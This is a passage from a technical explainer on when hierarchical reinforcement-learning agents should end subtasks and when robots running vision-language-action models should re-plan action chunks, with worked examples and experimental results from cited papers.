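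Switching to fresh choices at deployment lowered the mean in all twelve settings, by 6% to 28%. The one-stage design lowered it by another 10% to 61%, and this second reduction was larger than the first in ten of the twelve. So training for the right schedule usually mattered more here than switching to it afterwards.

The second saving doesn't measure only the training loss, though, because these agents had limited training and the one-stage design also changes what the options learn. The 61% reduction, with slips and four options, is the least typical. The switched policies in that setting have a standard deviation nearly as large as their mean, which suggests that a few were very slow. The one-stage design may have helped mostly by avoiding such failures.

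Making fresh choices from the start of training worked poorly. In some settings with slips, the agent was so slow that its curve ran off the paper's charts. This is partly because the agent explores less and partly because the options themselves are hard to learn. Suppose the delivery robot's worker is learning to reach the east doorway, and the manager changes the subgoal after three steps. The worker switches to a different subtask, so the record of its trip to the doorway ends before it receives the final reward. If this keeps happening, the worker gets little evidence about how to reach the doorway.

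Liu and Jing also tested agents trained with Hierarchical Actor-Critic, which keeps each subgoal until the agent reaches it or hits a step limit. At deployment, they had the agents choose new subgoals without waiting for either condition. The table shows success rates over ten training runs.

| Task | Finishes subgoals | Chooses afresh |
|---|---|---|
| AntReacher with random jumps | 49.1% ± 5.9 | 72.1% ± 2.9 |
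| AntReacher | 91.7% ± 1.4 | 94.0% ± 1.1 |
| UR5 (a robot arm) | 73.1% ± 4.4 | 76.3% ± 4.1 |
| AntFourrooms | 69.1% ± 5.7 | 71.3% ± 6.0 |

In AntReacher, a four-legged robot walks to a random location. For the first row, Liu and Jing added a 10% chance, every 10 steps, that the robot would jump to a random place on the map. They added these jumps only at deployment, so the agent had not trained with them. In one recorded run, the robot jumped at step 10 and then barely moved until step 23 because its worker was still pursuing a subgoal that was now far away. When the manager made fresh choices, it set a reachable subgoal straight away.

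This is close to the best case for choosing a new subgoal at every step, because a jump makes most subgoals useless at once. A manager that dropped its subgoal only after a jump might have achieved much of the same gain. Without jumps, the gains were 2 to 3 percentage points, and only the gain on AntReacher is clearly larger than chance would produce if the runs are treated as independent. The scores don't include the extra computation needed to run the manager at every step.

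Systems with a fixed goal period need an extra change before they can switch goals partway through, because their managers don't learn the value of a goal that is already underway. As before, the fix is to include the goal's elapsed time in what the manager learns from.

### Where fresh choices do harm

With three or more levels, choosing again from the top can make things worse. Suppose a building manager assigns the delivery robot to a wing, a wing manager picks a doorway, and a worker steers. The wing manager, which is trained to save battery, has already picked the east doorway, and finishing that trip is worth 10 to the building manager. But from the robot's current position, the wing manager would pick the west doorway, which uses less battery but is worth only 6 to the building manager.

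Under call-and-return execution, the robot continues east. If every level chooses again, the building manager picks the same wing, but the wing manager switches to the west doorway, and the value falls from 10 to 6. The building manager can't prevent this because it can choose a wing but not a doorway.

Liu and Jing give a counterexample of this kind and a *compatibility condition* that rules it out. The condition requires either that the hierarchy have only two levels or that the top task be able to choose every subtask available to any task below it. If the building manager could pick the east doorway itself, its best choice would be worth at least 10. Taken literally, the condition means that the top task must also be able to choose single movements, which few deep hierarchies are likely to allow.

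When the condition fails, a designer can still change the schedule one state at a time. Liu and Jing prove that it is safe to change who chooses next wherever this doesn't lower the expected value, measured by the top task's score. This is a many-level version of the interruption rule. Under it, the robot in the example would keep going east.

Interrupting is not always safe with two levels either. The guarantee applies when the manager's policy is optimal for the schedule it was trained on, and Liu and Jing warn that new choices can lower performance when the policy is still far from optimal. For such systems, they recommend learning when to interrupt instead of interrupting at every step.

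Managers that choose at random are another exception. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when a policy draws a short sequence of actions at random, drawing a new one at every step is not always best, even if computation time is no concern, because each draw can interrupt a movement that was going well. A delivery robot that is equally likely to pass a pillar on the left or the right will do fine if it sticks to one side, but if it draws again at every step, it may keep switching between sides in front of the pillar. The theorem of Harutyunyan and colleagues doesn't cover this case, since it assumes a manager that always picks the best option. The ordinary interruption rule does, because it keeps the current option unless a new draw would be better on average.

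## Learning when a subtask should end

A designer can let the system learn when each subtask should end, instead of fixing a period or writing an ending rule by hand. The ending rule β is then a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network that maps the current state to a probability of ending. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced the standard method, option-critic. It learns the options' policies, their ending rules and the manager's choices together, from the task's reward alone. The designer only has to specify the number of options.

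The learned endings can look sensible. In the four-room grid, Bacon and colleagues found that options were more likely to end near doorways, although nobody had programmed the system to treat doorways as useful. When they moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, the agent with options recovered faster than two agents that used only single moves. In Atari games, however, the options tended to get shorter as training went on.

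### The termination gradient

As in intra-option learning, the value of arriving in state s′ while running option o is an average of continuing and choosing afresh, weighted by the probability β that the option ends:

U(o, s′) = (1 − β)·Q(s′, o) + β·V(s′) = Q(s′, o) − β·A(s′, o)

Here A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′) is the *advantage* of the option, or how much more continuing is worth than choosing again. If continuing is worth 0.50 and choosing again is worth 0.56, the advantage is −0.06, so raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006 to the value on arrival.

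A change in the ending rule also affects every later arrival. Bacon and colleagues added up all these effects and proved that the total discounted reward, J, changes with the parameters ϑ of the ending rules as follows:

∂J/∂ϑ = −Σ μ(s′, o) · ∂β(s′, o)/∂ϑ · A(s′, o)

The sum runs over all states and options, and μ(s′, o) measures how often the agent arrives in s′ while running o, with later arrivals discounted. Training that follows this gradient acts as a gradual form of the interruption rule, making an option more likely to end where its advantage is negative and less likely to end where it is positive.

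Since U is linear in β, it is highest at β = 0 or β = 1 unless the advantage is zero. Training therefore pushes the option towards either always ending or never ending in a given state. The option can last for an intermediate time only if it continues in some states and ends in others.

### Why options shrink to one step

If the manager always picks the best option, V is the largest of the Q values, so no option can have a positive advantage. The best option has an advantage of zero, so training does not change its β, while every other option has a negative advantage, so its β rises. As Liu and Jing point out in *When Do Options Help?*, these updates can raise β but never lower it. Even the best option's β will rise over time, because errors in the estimates will sometimes put another option ahead, and each such error raises β a little.

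A manager that sometimes picks at random creates a slight push in the other direction. Suppose two options are worth 0.60 and 0.40, and the manager picks at random one time in ten. V is then 0.59, and the better option has an advantage of 0.01. If an error swaps the two estimates, the truly better option's advantage becomes −0.19, so one bad update cancels about nineteen good ones.

More accurate estimates would not remove the underlying problem, which is that single actions are enough for an optimal policy. The state in a Markov decision process carries all the relevant information, so an agent that can choose any action at every step can match whatever a committed agent achieves. Commitment therefore can't raise the best possible return, and an objective that contains only return gives no reason to keep options long. In the Atari experiments of Harb and colleagues, the average probability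 of ending an option rose quickly to 100% when nothing discouraged ending.

### When one option takes over

The opposite failure is that one option runs for the whole task. A single option can also contain an optimal policy, so an agent that never switches can earn as much reward as one that switches at every step. This failure can start when one option gains a small early lead. The manager then picks that option more often, so it gets more practice and improves further, while the others hardly learn.

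Liu and Jing showed that an agent may have little need for several options. In their four-room experiments, an agent with one option needed 307 steps on average to reach the goal, because in many states its policy had settled on a bad action early in training. When they made 10% of its actions random during the second half of training, the average fell to 55 steps in tests without random actions. An agent with eight options but without this extra exploration needed 56. The additional options had mainly made it less likely that every policy would be bad in the same state.

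An agent with one dominant option can still score well, but its manager has nothing left to decide. If the delivery robot has a single "deliver parcels" option, its manager can't redirect it to another doorway, and its owner has no subgoals to inspect or approve.

### Charging for each ending

The earliest of these remedies keeps return as the measure of success but requires a minimum gain before an option may end. Mann, Mankowitz and Mannor (2014), in *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options (TRIO)*, applied it to planning with options that a designer has already supplied. Their planner computes the values for the current options, shortens the options, and repeats. After t steps, it ends an option if

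Q(s, o) < V(s) − ρ(t)

In their experiments the margin ρ(t) was mostly λᵗ × R_max, where R_max is the largest reward for one step and λ is between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, continuing is worth 0.50 and a fresh choice 0.56, a difference of 0.06. With λ at 0.5 and R_max at 1, the margin is 0.063 after four steps and 0.031 after five, so the option continues at step four and ends at step five. By step ten the margin is only 0.001. A margin of this form therefore prevents very short options but has almost no effect once an option has run for longer.

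Mann and colleagues proved that repeatedly shortening options without a margin reaches the best result that changing only the ending rules can achieve. With a margin, they proved only that each round is at least as good as the last and that the process settles at a local optimum. They also had to switch the margin off wherever the previous round had ended an option early, because otherwise the planner could alternate between two sets of options forever.

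In one of their tests, bus lines ran in four directions and never stopped, so passengers could not reach a new shopping centre. The planner had to find where the lines should end. With a constant margin of 0.05, the planner used fewer stops than with no margin and still found an optimal route. In a warehouse task, where the agent had to decide when to restock, larger margins produced longer options but a lower return.

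The deliberation cost of Harb and colleagues brings a similar margin into option-critic. The system maximises reward minus η for each ending, even if the manager then picks the same option again. The value on arrival becomes

U(o, s′) = Q(s′, o) − β·(A(s′, o) + η)

Now β falls whenever A + η is positive, so an option should end only if a fresh choice is better by more than η. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) also describes the cost as the margin by which a new option must beat the current one.

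The next table shows the effect of several costs in the state with values of 0.50 and 0.56. In this example, β comes from a sigmoid function (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) with its own parameter for this state, and it starts at 0.5. The learning rate is 0.25, as in the four-room experiments, and the values stay fixed.

| Cost η | A + η | What happens to β | Visits to reach 0.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
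| 0 | −0.06 | Rises towards 1 | About 890 |
| 0.02 | −0.04 | Rises towards 1 | About 1,330 |
| 0.05 | −0.01 | Rises towards 1 | About 5,300 |
| 0.06 | 0 | Stays at 0.5 | Never |
| 0.10 | +0.04 | Falls towards 0 | About 1,330 |

The cost determines the direction of learning, and its distance from the break-even point determines the speed. With a cost of 0.05, the robot would still continue past the side corridor about half the time after hundreds of visits, even though ending the subtask there is better.

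The table also shows why the cost η is hard to tune. If η is larger than the gap in nearly every state, options never end, and if it is smaller than the usual errors in the estimates, they still collapse. The right value also scales with the rewards, so a designer who multiplies all rewards by ten must multiply η by ten to get the same behaviour.

### What the cost did in Atari games

Harb and colleagues tested two versions of the cost. The immediate version counts only the ending the agent is about to make. The full version also counts the discounted cost of later endings, so it can favour switching now to avoid several switches later. The table shows final scores at the three cost levels they tested with both versions.

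| Setting | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| Immediate, 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| Immediate, 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| Immediate, 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| Full, 0.01 | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| Full, 0.02 | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
| Full, 0.03 | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |

The immediate cost of 0.02 beat no cost in all four games. It also made the options easier to interpret. In Amidar, where the player moves along a grid of paths, options with a cost ended mostly at intersections, while those without one ended everywhere.

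The full version is more principled, but its results were erratic. In Asterix it scored 700 with a cost of 0.01 and 8,700 with 0.025, and in Hero it scored 0 with 0.005. Harb and colleagues give no measure of spread for these scores, so the differences may be largely variation between runs. The results also don't show that options help. A3C, the learning method their system builds on, has no options, yet its published scores were 552 in Breakout and 28,766 in Hero, higher than any of theirs. Those tests used different starting positions, so the scores may not be directly comparable.

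The commitment loss described earlier adds the manager's model error to this kind of loss, which is a reason to limit how long an option lasts.

### Costs that adjust themselves

Two later methods try to avoid a hand-picked cost. Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, set it to

η = 1/(1 + κ)

The paper describes κ as the time the agent has spent in an option, so the penalty for ending falls as the option goes on. But its algorithm updates κ only when an option ends. The update is meant to add 1 to κ if the new option is the same as the previous one and to reset κ otherwise. In the worked state, where the gap is 0.06, ending the option would become favourable only once κ reached 16.

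Compared with option-critic without a cost, the method raised the average reward during training from 329 to 415 on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), from 191 to 226 on Lunar Lander, and from 681 to 1,287 on a simulated four-legged robot. Leal and colleagues did not report this average for a tuned fixed cost, so the comparison doesn't show that adjusting the cost helps. They also warn that the agent may come to depend too much on one option.

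Anyone reimplementing the method should check the printed algorithm, which probably contains two misprints. It has a plus sign where option-critic has a minus, which would make good options end sooner. It also records each new option as the previous one before making the next comparison, so the count would never reset.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* sets the cost according to the difference in value between the current option and the best alternative, instead of by duration. A separate function learns to predict this difference. The system can't learn the cost by maximising return, because any positive cost lowers the return, so the best cost would always be zero.

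When the manager always picks the best option, that option has an advantage of zero, so option-critic never lowers its β. This cost does lower it, because it is positive for the best option. Every other option has a negative advantage and a cost of zero, so its β rises. In the worked state the option ends, because a fresh choice is better. If the values were reversed and the option were better by 0.06, the cost would be 0.06 and the option would continue.

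The paper compared the methods in the four-room grid, with ten training runs per method. The table gives averages per trip. Endings include cases where the manager picks the same option again, while switches include only changes to a different option.

| Cost | Steps to the goal | Endings | Switches | Steps per option run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Fixed, 0.005 | 33.0 | 18.5 | 10.3 | 1.7 |
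| Fixed, 0.01 | 30.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Falls with duration | 68.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| Set by the value gap | 19.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The duration-based cost produced by far the longest options and the longest trips. This is probably because the cost starts at 1 and the reward at the goal is also 1, so switching options can never gain that much. Options then stop ending, and the cost stays high because it falls only when they end.

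The value-gap cost also did best in Pinball, the ball-steering task. After the goal moved, the agent using it reached the new goal in 52% of the first ten episodes, compared with 18% with a fixed cost and 15% with the duration-based one. But results varied widely between runs, and the 34-percentage-point lead over the fixed cost is only a little over twice its standard error. The fixed cost was also only 0.02, in a task that gives 10,000 points for reaching the goal and deducts 1 for an idle step. Unless the system rescaled the rewards, a cost that small would have little effect, so the experiment may effectively compare the value-gap cost with no cost.

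### Ending where the outcome is predictable

In *The Termination Critic*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) trained the ending rule, β, to make the state where an option ends as predictable as possible, rather than to increase return. They still trained the options' policies on reward. They measured predictability by the entropy H(X_f | o), where X_f is the state in which option o ends. An option that always ends at the east doorway has an entropy of 0 bits. One that ends at either of two doorways equally often has 1 bit, and one that ends equally often in any of 16 cells has 4 bits.

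To lower the entropy, the system learns to predict where each option will end from any starting state. It raises β in states where the option often ends and lowers it where continuing would probably lead to a more common endpoint. Suppose the "east doorway" option ends at the doorway 80% of the time and in a side corridor 5% of the time. If a robot in the corridor would reach the doorway by continuing, the main term of the update is ln 0.05 − ln 0.80, or about −2.8, and β in the corridor falls. A second term corrects for where the trip began.

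Any single ending point would minimise the entropy, but the method tends to settle on states that the option visits often. In the four-room grid, the endings clustered in small regions, whereas option-critic with a deliberation cost tended to end its options either always or never. The termination critic also learned faster across the settings that Harutyunyan and colleagues tried. In a separate planning test, options with more predictable endings generally helped a planner find good policies sooner, though even random options were better than single moves alone.

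However, the rule ignores changes in value. In the worked state, a fresh choice is worth 0.06 more, but this doesn't affect the rule's decision. If someone locks the east doorway, the option will still try to end there. A designer would need to add the interruption rule for such cases, perhaps with a margin at run time.

Options with predictable endings may not differ from one another, since they could all end at the same doorway. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) therefore trains the endings for diversity instead. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) ends options in states where the available options behave most differently, such as hallways.

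### An early error that never gets corrected

A learned ending rule can also keep an agent in a bad option forever. Liu and Jing gave a simple example with one state and two options, each containing two actions. Each action in the better option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 3/4. Both actions in the worse option always give a reward of 1/2.

The agent first tries each action once, starting with the good option's actions. With probability 1/16, both of those actions give a reward of 0. The agent's estimates are then 0 for the good option and 1/2 for the worse one, which is now running.

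The manager explores by adding a bonus to the estimate of any option it has rarely tried. The bonus eventually makes it propose the good option, but the test for ending the current option compares the estimates without the bonus. Continuing looks worth 1/2 and switching looks worth 0, so the current option does not end. The agent never tries the good option again, so that option's estimate stays at 0 and the agent loses 1/4 per step on average for as long as it runs.

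The expected loss after T steps, averaged over lucky and unlucky starts, is at least (T − 2)/64, or about 15,600 points after a million steps. An agent that chooses afresh at every step loses at most about 890 points over the same period, because nothing stops it from exploring. A deliberation cost would make the trap worse, because the good option would have to beat the other by an even larger margin.

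Sutton and colleagues' interruption theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the true values are known and the manager is fixed. With the true values, 3/4 and 1/2, the rule would drop the worse option immediately. Here the agent only has estimates, and the ending rule blocks the trials that would correct them.

Ending the option at the start of each episode is not enough to fix the problem. In Liu and Jing's second example, the first step of every episode forces the agent into the worse option, so it is back in the trap by the second step. Training has to ensure that the agent actually runs the options it proposes to explore, for example by ending the running option at random now and then.

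The blocking can also help by chance, since not exploring avoids a few wasted steps if the current option is the best. In Liu and Jing's grid experiments with two options, agents with learned endings needed 12% to 24% fewer steps during late training than agents that always ended their options. With eight options, they needed 11% to 37% more. This fits their explanation, because a manager with more options has more exploring to do.

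Options with learned endings and options that ended after every step showed no clear difference in tests after training on a version of the task that rewards short paths. Going from one option to eight reduced the average trip from 962 steps to 117 with learned endings, and from 963 to 122 with options that ended after every step. So in this grid, the benefit of more options did not come from keeping them for longer.

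### Choosing the duration in advance

A manager can also choose a duration together with each subgoal, as in HiTS, the system to which Bortkiewicz and colleagues added interruption. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021) introduced HiTS in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals*. For the delivery robot, the manager might set the subgoal of being at the lift in 80 steps. The worker's inputs include the time left, and its task is to be at the target when that time runs out, rather than to get there as fast as possible.

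Timed subgoals matter when the world moves independently of the robot. If the lift arrives in 80 steps, a robot that gets there after 50 gains nothing and may block people getting out. Timed subgoals also make the manager's past experience more reliable. In Hierarchical Actor-Critic, the worker reaches a subgoal faster as it improves, so the lift is in a different position when the same subgoal ends later in training. With a timed subgoal, the manager chooses again after 80 steps whether the worker is fast or slow.

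Gürtler and colleagues tested HiTS in three moving environments: the drawbridge and moving-platform tasks described earlier and a simulated game of tennis. HiTS learned to solve them, while Hierarchical Actor-Critic failed to learn stable solutions.

A duration chosen in advance can allow only for changes the manager can predict. If the lift breaks down after 20 steps, the robot is still committed for another 60, which is why interruption remained useful when Bortkiewicz and colleagues added it. Learning durations this way also doesn't remove the pressure towards short commitments, because without a penalty for each decision, the manager loses nothing by choosing a duration of one step every time.

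### Checking what the system has learned

The average duration can hide both kinds of failure. If half of the options last one step and the other half last 59, the average is 30. A histogram of durations for each option shows both groups. It can also suggest that the system ends options almost at random, regardless of the state. If β is 0.1 everywhere, the average duration is 10 steps, but the histogram declines smoothly, with 10% of runs lasting a single step and about 12% lasting more than 20.

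Switches to a different option should be counted separately from endings. In the four-room comparison above, the agent without a cost ended an option 17.1 times per trip but switched only 7.4 times, so more than half of the endings led back to the same option. Its average trip of 26.6 steps contained 8.4 stretches with a single option, or about 3.2 steps per stretch. With the value-gap cost, the average trip had 19.1 steps and 6.0 stretches, which is also about 3.2 steps per stretch. The value-gap cost therefore reduced how often the manager had to decide, but it did not make the agent stay with one option for longer.

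To check whether one option has taken over, a designer should measure each option's share of steps rather than its share of choices, because a dominant option may be chosen only once per trip. If the shares are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the system is using little more than one of its four options. The designer should calculate the shares separately for each training run, because averages across runs can look balanced even when a different option dominates each run.

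A more demanding test keeps the trained options but replaces their learned endings with a fixed period. The designer should tune that period as carefully as the learned system, include a period of one step, and retrain the manager for each schedule. It is also worth training a single option with enough exploration, because that did well in Liu and Jing's grid. The experiments above mostly compare learned endings with each other, and the closest to this test is Liu and Jing's comparison with a period of one step. If a tuned fixed period scores as well as the learned endings and responds as quickly when someone locks a door, it is the better choice, because its timing is predictable and it has no ending rule that could collapse.

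## How many predicted actions a robot should execute before looking again

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cube in the bowl" into motor commands. A VLA is usually too slow to run for every command, so it predicts a sequence of actions, called an *action chunk*. The robot executes some of these actions before the model runs again with new images.

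Executing predicted actions without looking again is a stricter commitment than pursuing a subgoal, which leaves the worker free to adjust each movement. A robot that commits to 25 predicted actions doesn't use new camera images until it has executed them all, so if the cup it is reaching for slides away, the gripper closes where the cup used to be.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, distinguish three quantities:

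- the *prediction horizon*, H, is the number of actions in a chunk;
- the *execution horizon*, s, is the number of those actions the robot executes before it switches to a new chunk;
- the *inference delay*, d, is the number of control steps between taking an image and having the chunk computed from it.

Designers often set s to about half of H and discard the remaining actions.

### Why not look after every action

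Executing only the first action of each chunk would keep the robot's information fresh, but it can fail even when computation is fast enough.

VLAs are prone to jitter, like the delivery robot that kept switching sides in front of the pillar, because they imitate people who do the same task in different ways. If some demonstrators reach over an obstacle and others reach under it, the model may pick either route each time it runs. *Adaptive Action Chunking via Multi-Chunk Q Value Estimation* (Shin, Chae and colleagues, 2026), another version of the value-guided paper that raised this point earlier, gives an example from a large simulated maze. A four-legged robot that chose one action at a time moved back and forth near its starting point. When it always executed five actions at a time, it got further but handled corners badly and ran out of time.

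Temporal ensembling, which averages the overlapping predictions of successive chunks, makes the motion smoother but can still fail. If one chunk goes over an obstacle and the next goes under it, their average may hit the obstacle.

A robot can also stall if it executes too few actions before looking again. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, tested π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on a real arm with chunks of 50 actions. The model tended to predict very small movements at the start of each chunk. When the arm executed only 5 actions per chunk, it kept hesitating, and in ten attempts to put a Rubik's cube on a plate it never reached the cube. Its average progress through the task was 81.5% with 10 actions per chunk, but fell to 51.5% with all 50 because the arm often lost track of the object and dropped it.

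Wang and colleagues also use a simple model to explain why a middle value is best. Suppose each switch between chunks adds a penalty of δ, and the error within a chunk of s actions adds up to k·s·log s. The total penalty per step is then δ/s + k·log s, which is lowest at s = δ/k. Doubling the switching penalty doubles the best horizon, whereas the square-root formula for the goal period would lengthen it by only 41%. The two formulas differ because they assume errors grow at different rates. Wang and colleagues use theirs only to show that a best horizon exists, and a designer would still have to find it by testing.

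### A timing example

In Black and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 predicts actions in chunks of 50 and the robot executes 50 actions per second, so one chunk covers one second. Their method takes 97 milliseconds to compute a chunk, and network latency adds another 10 to 20, so the total delay is about 6 steps of 20 milliseconds each. The table below uses a delay of exactly 6 steps, or 120 milliseconds.

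Under *synchronous* execution, the robot executes, say, 25 actions, then takes an image and stands still until the next chunk is ready. Under *asynchronous* execution, it takes the image 6 steps before it needs the new chunk and keeps moving while the model runs. By the time the new chunk arrives, its first 6 actions are out of date, so the robot starts with the seventh.

| Execution | Time standing still | Age of the image behind each action | Slowest response to a change |
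|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, s = 25 | 19% | 0.12 to 0.60 s | 0.74 s |
| Asynchronous, s = 25 | 0% | 0.12 to 0.60 s | 0.62 s |
| Synchronous, s = 6 | 50% | 0.12 to 0.22 s | 0.36 s |
| Asynchronous, s = 6 | 0% | 0.12 to 0.22 s | 0.24 s |

The robot responds most slowly when something changes just after it takes an image. A cube on a belt moving at 5 centimetres per second would then travel 3.7 centimetres before the robot responded in the first case, and 1.2 centimetres in the last. Asynchronous execution removes the pauses, but the images used to predict the actions are just as old. Only a shorter execution horizon or a faster model makes them more recent.

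The delay also limits the choice of s. If s is less than 6, the next chunk is not ready in time, and if s is more than 44, the current chunk runs out before its replacement arrives. Black and colleagues mention a larger VLA that took 321 milliseconds even after its developers optimised it for speed. With the same control rate and chunk length, that delay would narrow the range to 16–34 actions.

### Computing the next chunk while the current one runs

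Asynchronous execution can make a robot jerk when it switches between chunks, for example if the old chunk goes over an obstacle and the new one goes under it. *Real-time chunking*, a method from Black and colleagues, makes each new chunk continue the old one. It adapts inpainting, an image-editing technique in which a model fills in the missing part of a picture to match the rest.

With 50 actions per chunk, s = 25 and a delay of 6 steps, the method treats the new chunk in three parts:

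1. It holds the first 6 actions to those of the old chunk, because the robot will execute those while the model runs.
2. It pulls the next 19 towards the old chunk, with a strength that falls from one action to the next.
3. It leaves the last 25 free, because the old chunk has no actions for that period.

The model generates a chunk of actions by starting from random noise and refining it in several rounds. In each round, real-time chunking adds a correction that moves the result towards the actions in the previous chunk. The method works with an existing model without retraining.

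Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on two-armed robots with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. They also added 100 or 200 milliseconds of artificial delay. The robot using real-time chunking worked just as fast with the added delay, while the synchronous robot slowed down steadily. Temporal ensembling made the robot shake so much at these delays that it triggered the protective stop.

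In simulated tasks such as throwing and catching, real-time chunking always did better with a shorter execution horizon, but a simple asynchronous method that ignored the previous chunk did not. This suggests that much of the harm from looking frequently comes from mismatches between consecutive chunks.

While the model runs, the robot still cannot change the actions it has already committed to. With 200 milliseconds of added delay, these cover about 16 steps, or a third of a second. The pull towards the old chunk is also unhelpful when that chunk has become wrong, for example because someone has put a hand in the robot's path. A stop order needs to bypass both the committed actions and this pull.

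The correction takes time to compute: π0.5 needs 97 milliseconds with it and 76 without. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) raises this objection and instead trains the model in advance to cope with the delay, which adds no computation at run time. Real-time chunking makes short execution horizons safer, but the designer still has to choose the minimum horizon.

### A test with moving objects

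In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared many of these choices on tasks where delay matters. They used π0.5 in two simulated benchmarks and on a real arm that had to place a cylinder in a moving cup, grasp a rolling can, or pick a red cube from a conveyor belt. The belt carried three cubes and was stationary or moved at 2.5 or 5 centimetres per second.

They first varied the prediction horizon, training a separate model for each length. The best length was 25 actions in a simulator running at 25 steps per second and 30 actions in one running at 30. Both lengths cover one second of motion, which is another reason to choose periods in seconds and convert them to steps.

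The best execution horizon depended on how long the model had trained. On the belt, with chunks of 20 actions, a model trained for 1,000 steps did best when it executed 5 actions at a time (71% success), and one trained for 5,000 steps did best with 15 (67%). The longer-trained model barely moved at the start of each chunk. If it looked again after 5 actions, the scene had hardly changed, so it predicted the same slow start. The next table shows the effect on its successful trials.

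| Actions executed per chunk | Model calls per trial | Wait for a new chunk's first action | Time to complete the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.0 | 0.145 s | 15.1 s |
| 10 | 22.5 | 0.144 s | 11.0 s |
| 15 | 12.1 | 0.143 s | 8.6 s |
| Chosen by AAC | 12.1 | 0.285 s | 7.4 s |

With 5 actions per chunk, the robot made five times as many calls to the model as with 15 and took almost twice as long. A designer should therefore test a range of execution horizons again after retraining a model, even for the same task.

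The last row is *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), or AAC, which chooses the horizon from the model's uncertainty. In this test it drew 20 chunks from the same image and measured how much they differed at each step. It then stopped at the step where the average difference jumped most, provided the robot had moved a minimum amount by then. AAC never beat the best fixed horizon, and it failed on the stationary and fast belts. Its short completion time is misleading, because the table leaves out failed trials.

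Li, Han and colleagues argue that uncertainty is the wrong signal for deciding when to look again. The sampled chunks differ a lot when several movements would work equally well, even though a new image wouldn't help the robot choose between them. The samples are similar when the model is confident, even if the cube is about to move out of reach. Drawing 20 chunks also doubled the wait for each new chunk. But the test covers only one implementation on one belt, so a version that needs less computation might do better.

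#### Scheduling mattered more than speed alone

With 10 actions per chunk, synchronous execution succeeded in 20% of trials on the moving belt, compared with 60% to 75% for the asynchronous methods. These methods also differ in other ways, but a simulated task with a single policy showed the same pattern, and the gap grew as the horizon shrank.

Delivering actions sooner did not by itself raise the success rate on the belt. FASTER, which sends out the first actions before the rest of the chunk is ready, succeeded about as often as real-time chunking, even though in a separate timing test it delivered its first action in about 0.1 seconds and real-time chunking took over 0.3. ABPolicy performed best on the belt. It represents the motion as a smooth curve and refits each new curve to the robot's recent movements.

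Raising the action rate from 20 to 30 per second had the largest effect on the fast belt. ABPolicy went from 2 successes in 15 trials to 14, and FASTER from 0 to 5. Li, Han and colleagues attribute this to the robot finishing each chunk sooner, which gives the cube less time to move. But the demonstrations were at 20 actions per second, so playing actions back at 30 also makes the arm move about 50% faster. Some of the improvement may come from a faster arm being better able to catch a moving cube.

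They also tried changing the policy by training a small network to steer the VLA's random draws, which raised the 1,000-step model's average success from 49% to between 64% and 69%. Executing 5 actions at a time gave 71% with no extra training.

Each execution-horizon result in the belt experiment comes from 45 trials, with only 15 at each belt speed, and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The differences between the best methods are therefore uncertain, but the gap between synchronous and asynchronous execution is large enough to take seriously.

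### Signals for looking again

With a fixed horizon, a robot executes the same number of actions before looking again whether it is crossing an empty stretch of table or closing the last centimetre before a grasp. Newer methods try to commit for longer over the empty table and look sooner near the grasp.

**Attention weights.** *Attention* lets each part of a model's output draw on the inputs and on other parts of the output. Wang and colleagues found that every action in a chunk draws on the same parts of the image. The later actions therefore rely on details that may be out of date. They also found that actions near the start of a chunk draw strongly on the first action, but this link weakens further into the chunk.

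The AutoHorizon method uses this pattern to estimate how far ahead the model can predict. For each action in the chunk, it averages the positions of the actions that action draws on. The robot then executes the actions up to the first sudden shift in this average. The method needs access to the model's internal weights but almost no extra computation. On the real arm, it set longer horizons while the arm was reaching for an object and shorter ones while the arm was grasping it.

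Attention within a chunk measures how the predicted actions relate to one another, which may have little to do with the robot's surroundings. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) criticises this method for overlooking stale observations, and instead measures how widely each action's attention spreads over the image and instruction. Neither method can react to a change that happens after the robot takes the image.

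**Agreement among predicted futures.** Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Commit While Futures Agree*, point out that different movements can have the same result, and that nearly identical movements can have different results when the robot is close to contact. Moving a gripper to the left or right of a bottle may not matter in open space, but a difference of a few millimetres near the bottle can determine whether the gripper grasps it or knocks it over.

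Their method, CA3C, draws three chunks and uses a *world model*, a network that predicts what the camera would show after each action, to work out the consequences of each. At each future step it calculates

disagreement = (differences between the three futures) / (total predicted change)

Dividing by the total change keeps ordinary progress from counting as disagreement. If the scene changes by 10 units and 2 of them depend on which chunk the robot follows, the disagreement is 0.2. If disagreement starts to rise faster at some point, the robot executes the actions up to that point. Otherwise, it executes the longest stretch allowed. It follows the chunk whose predicted future is closest to the average of the three.

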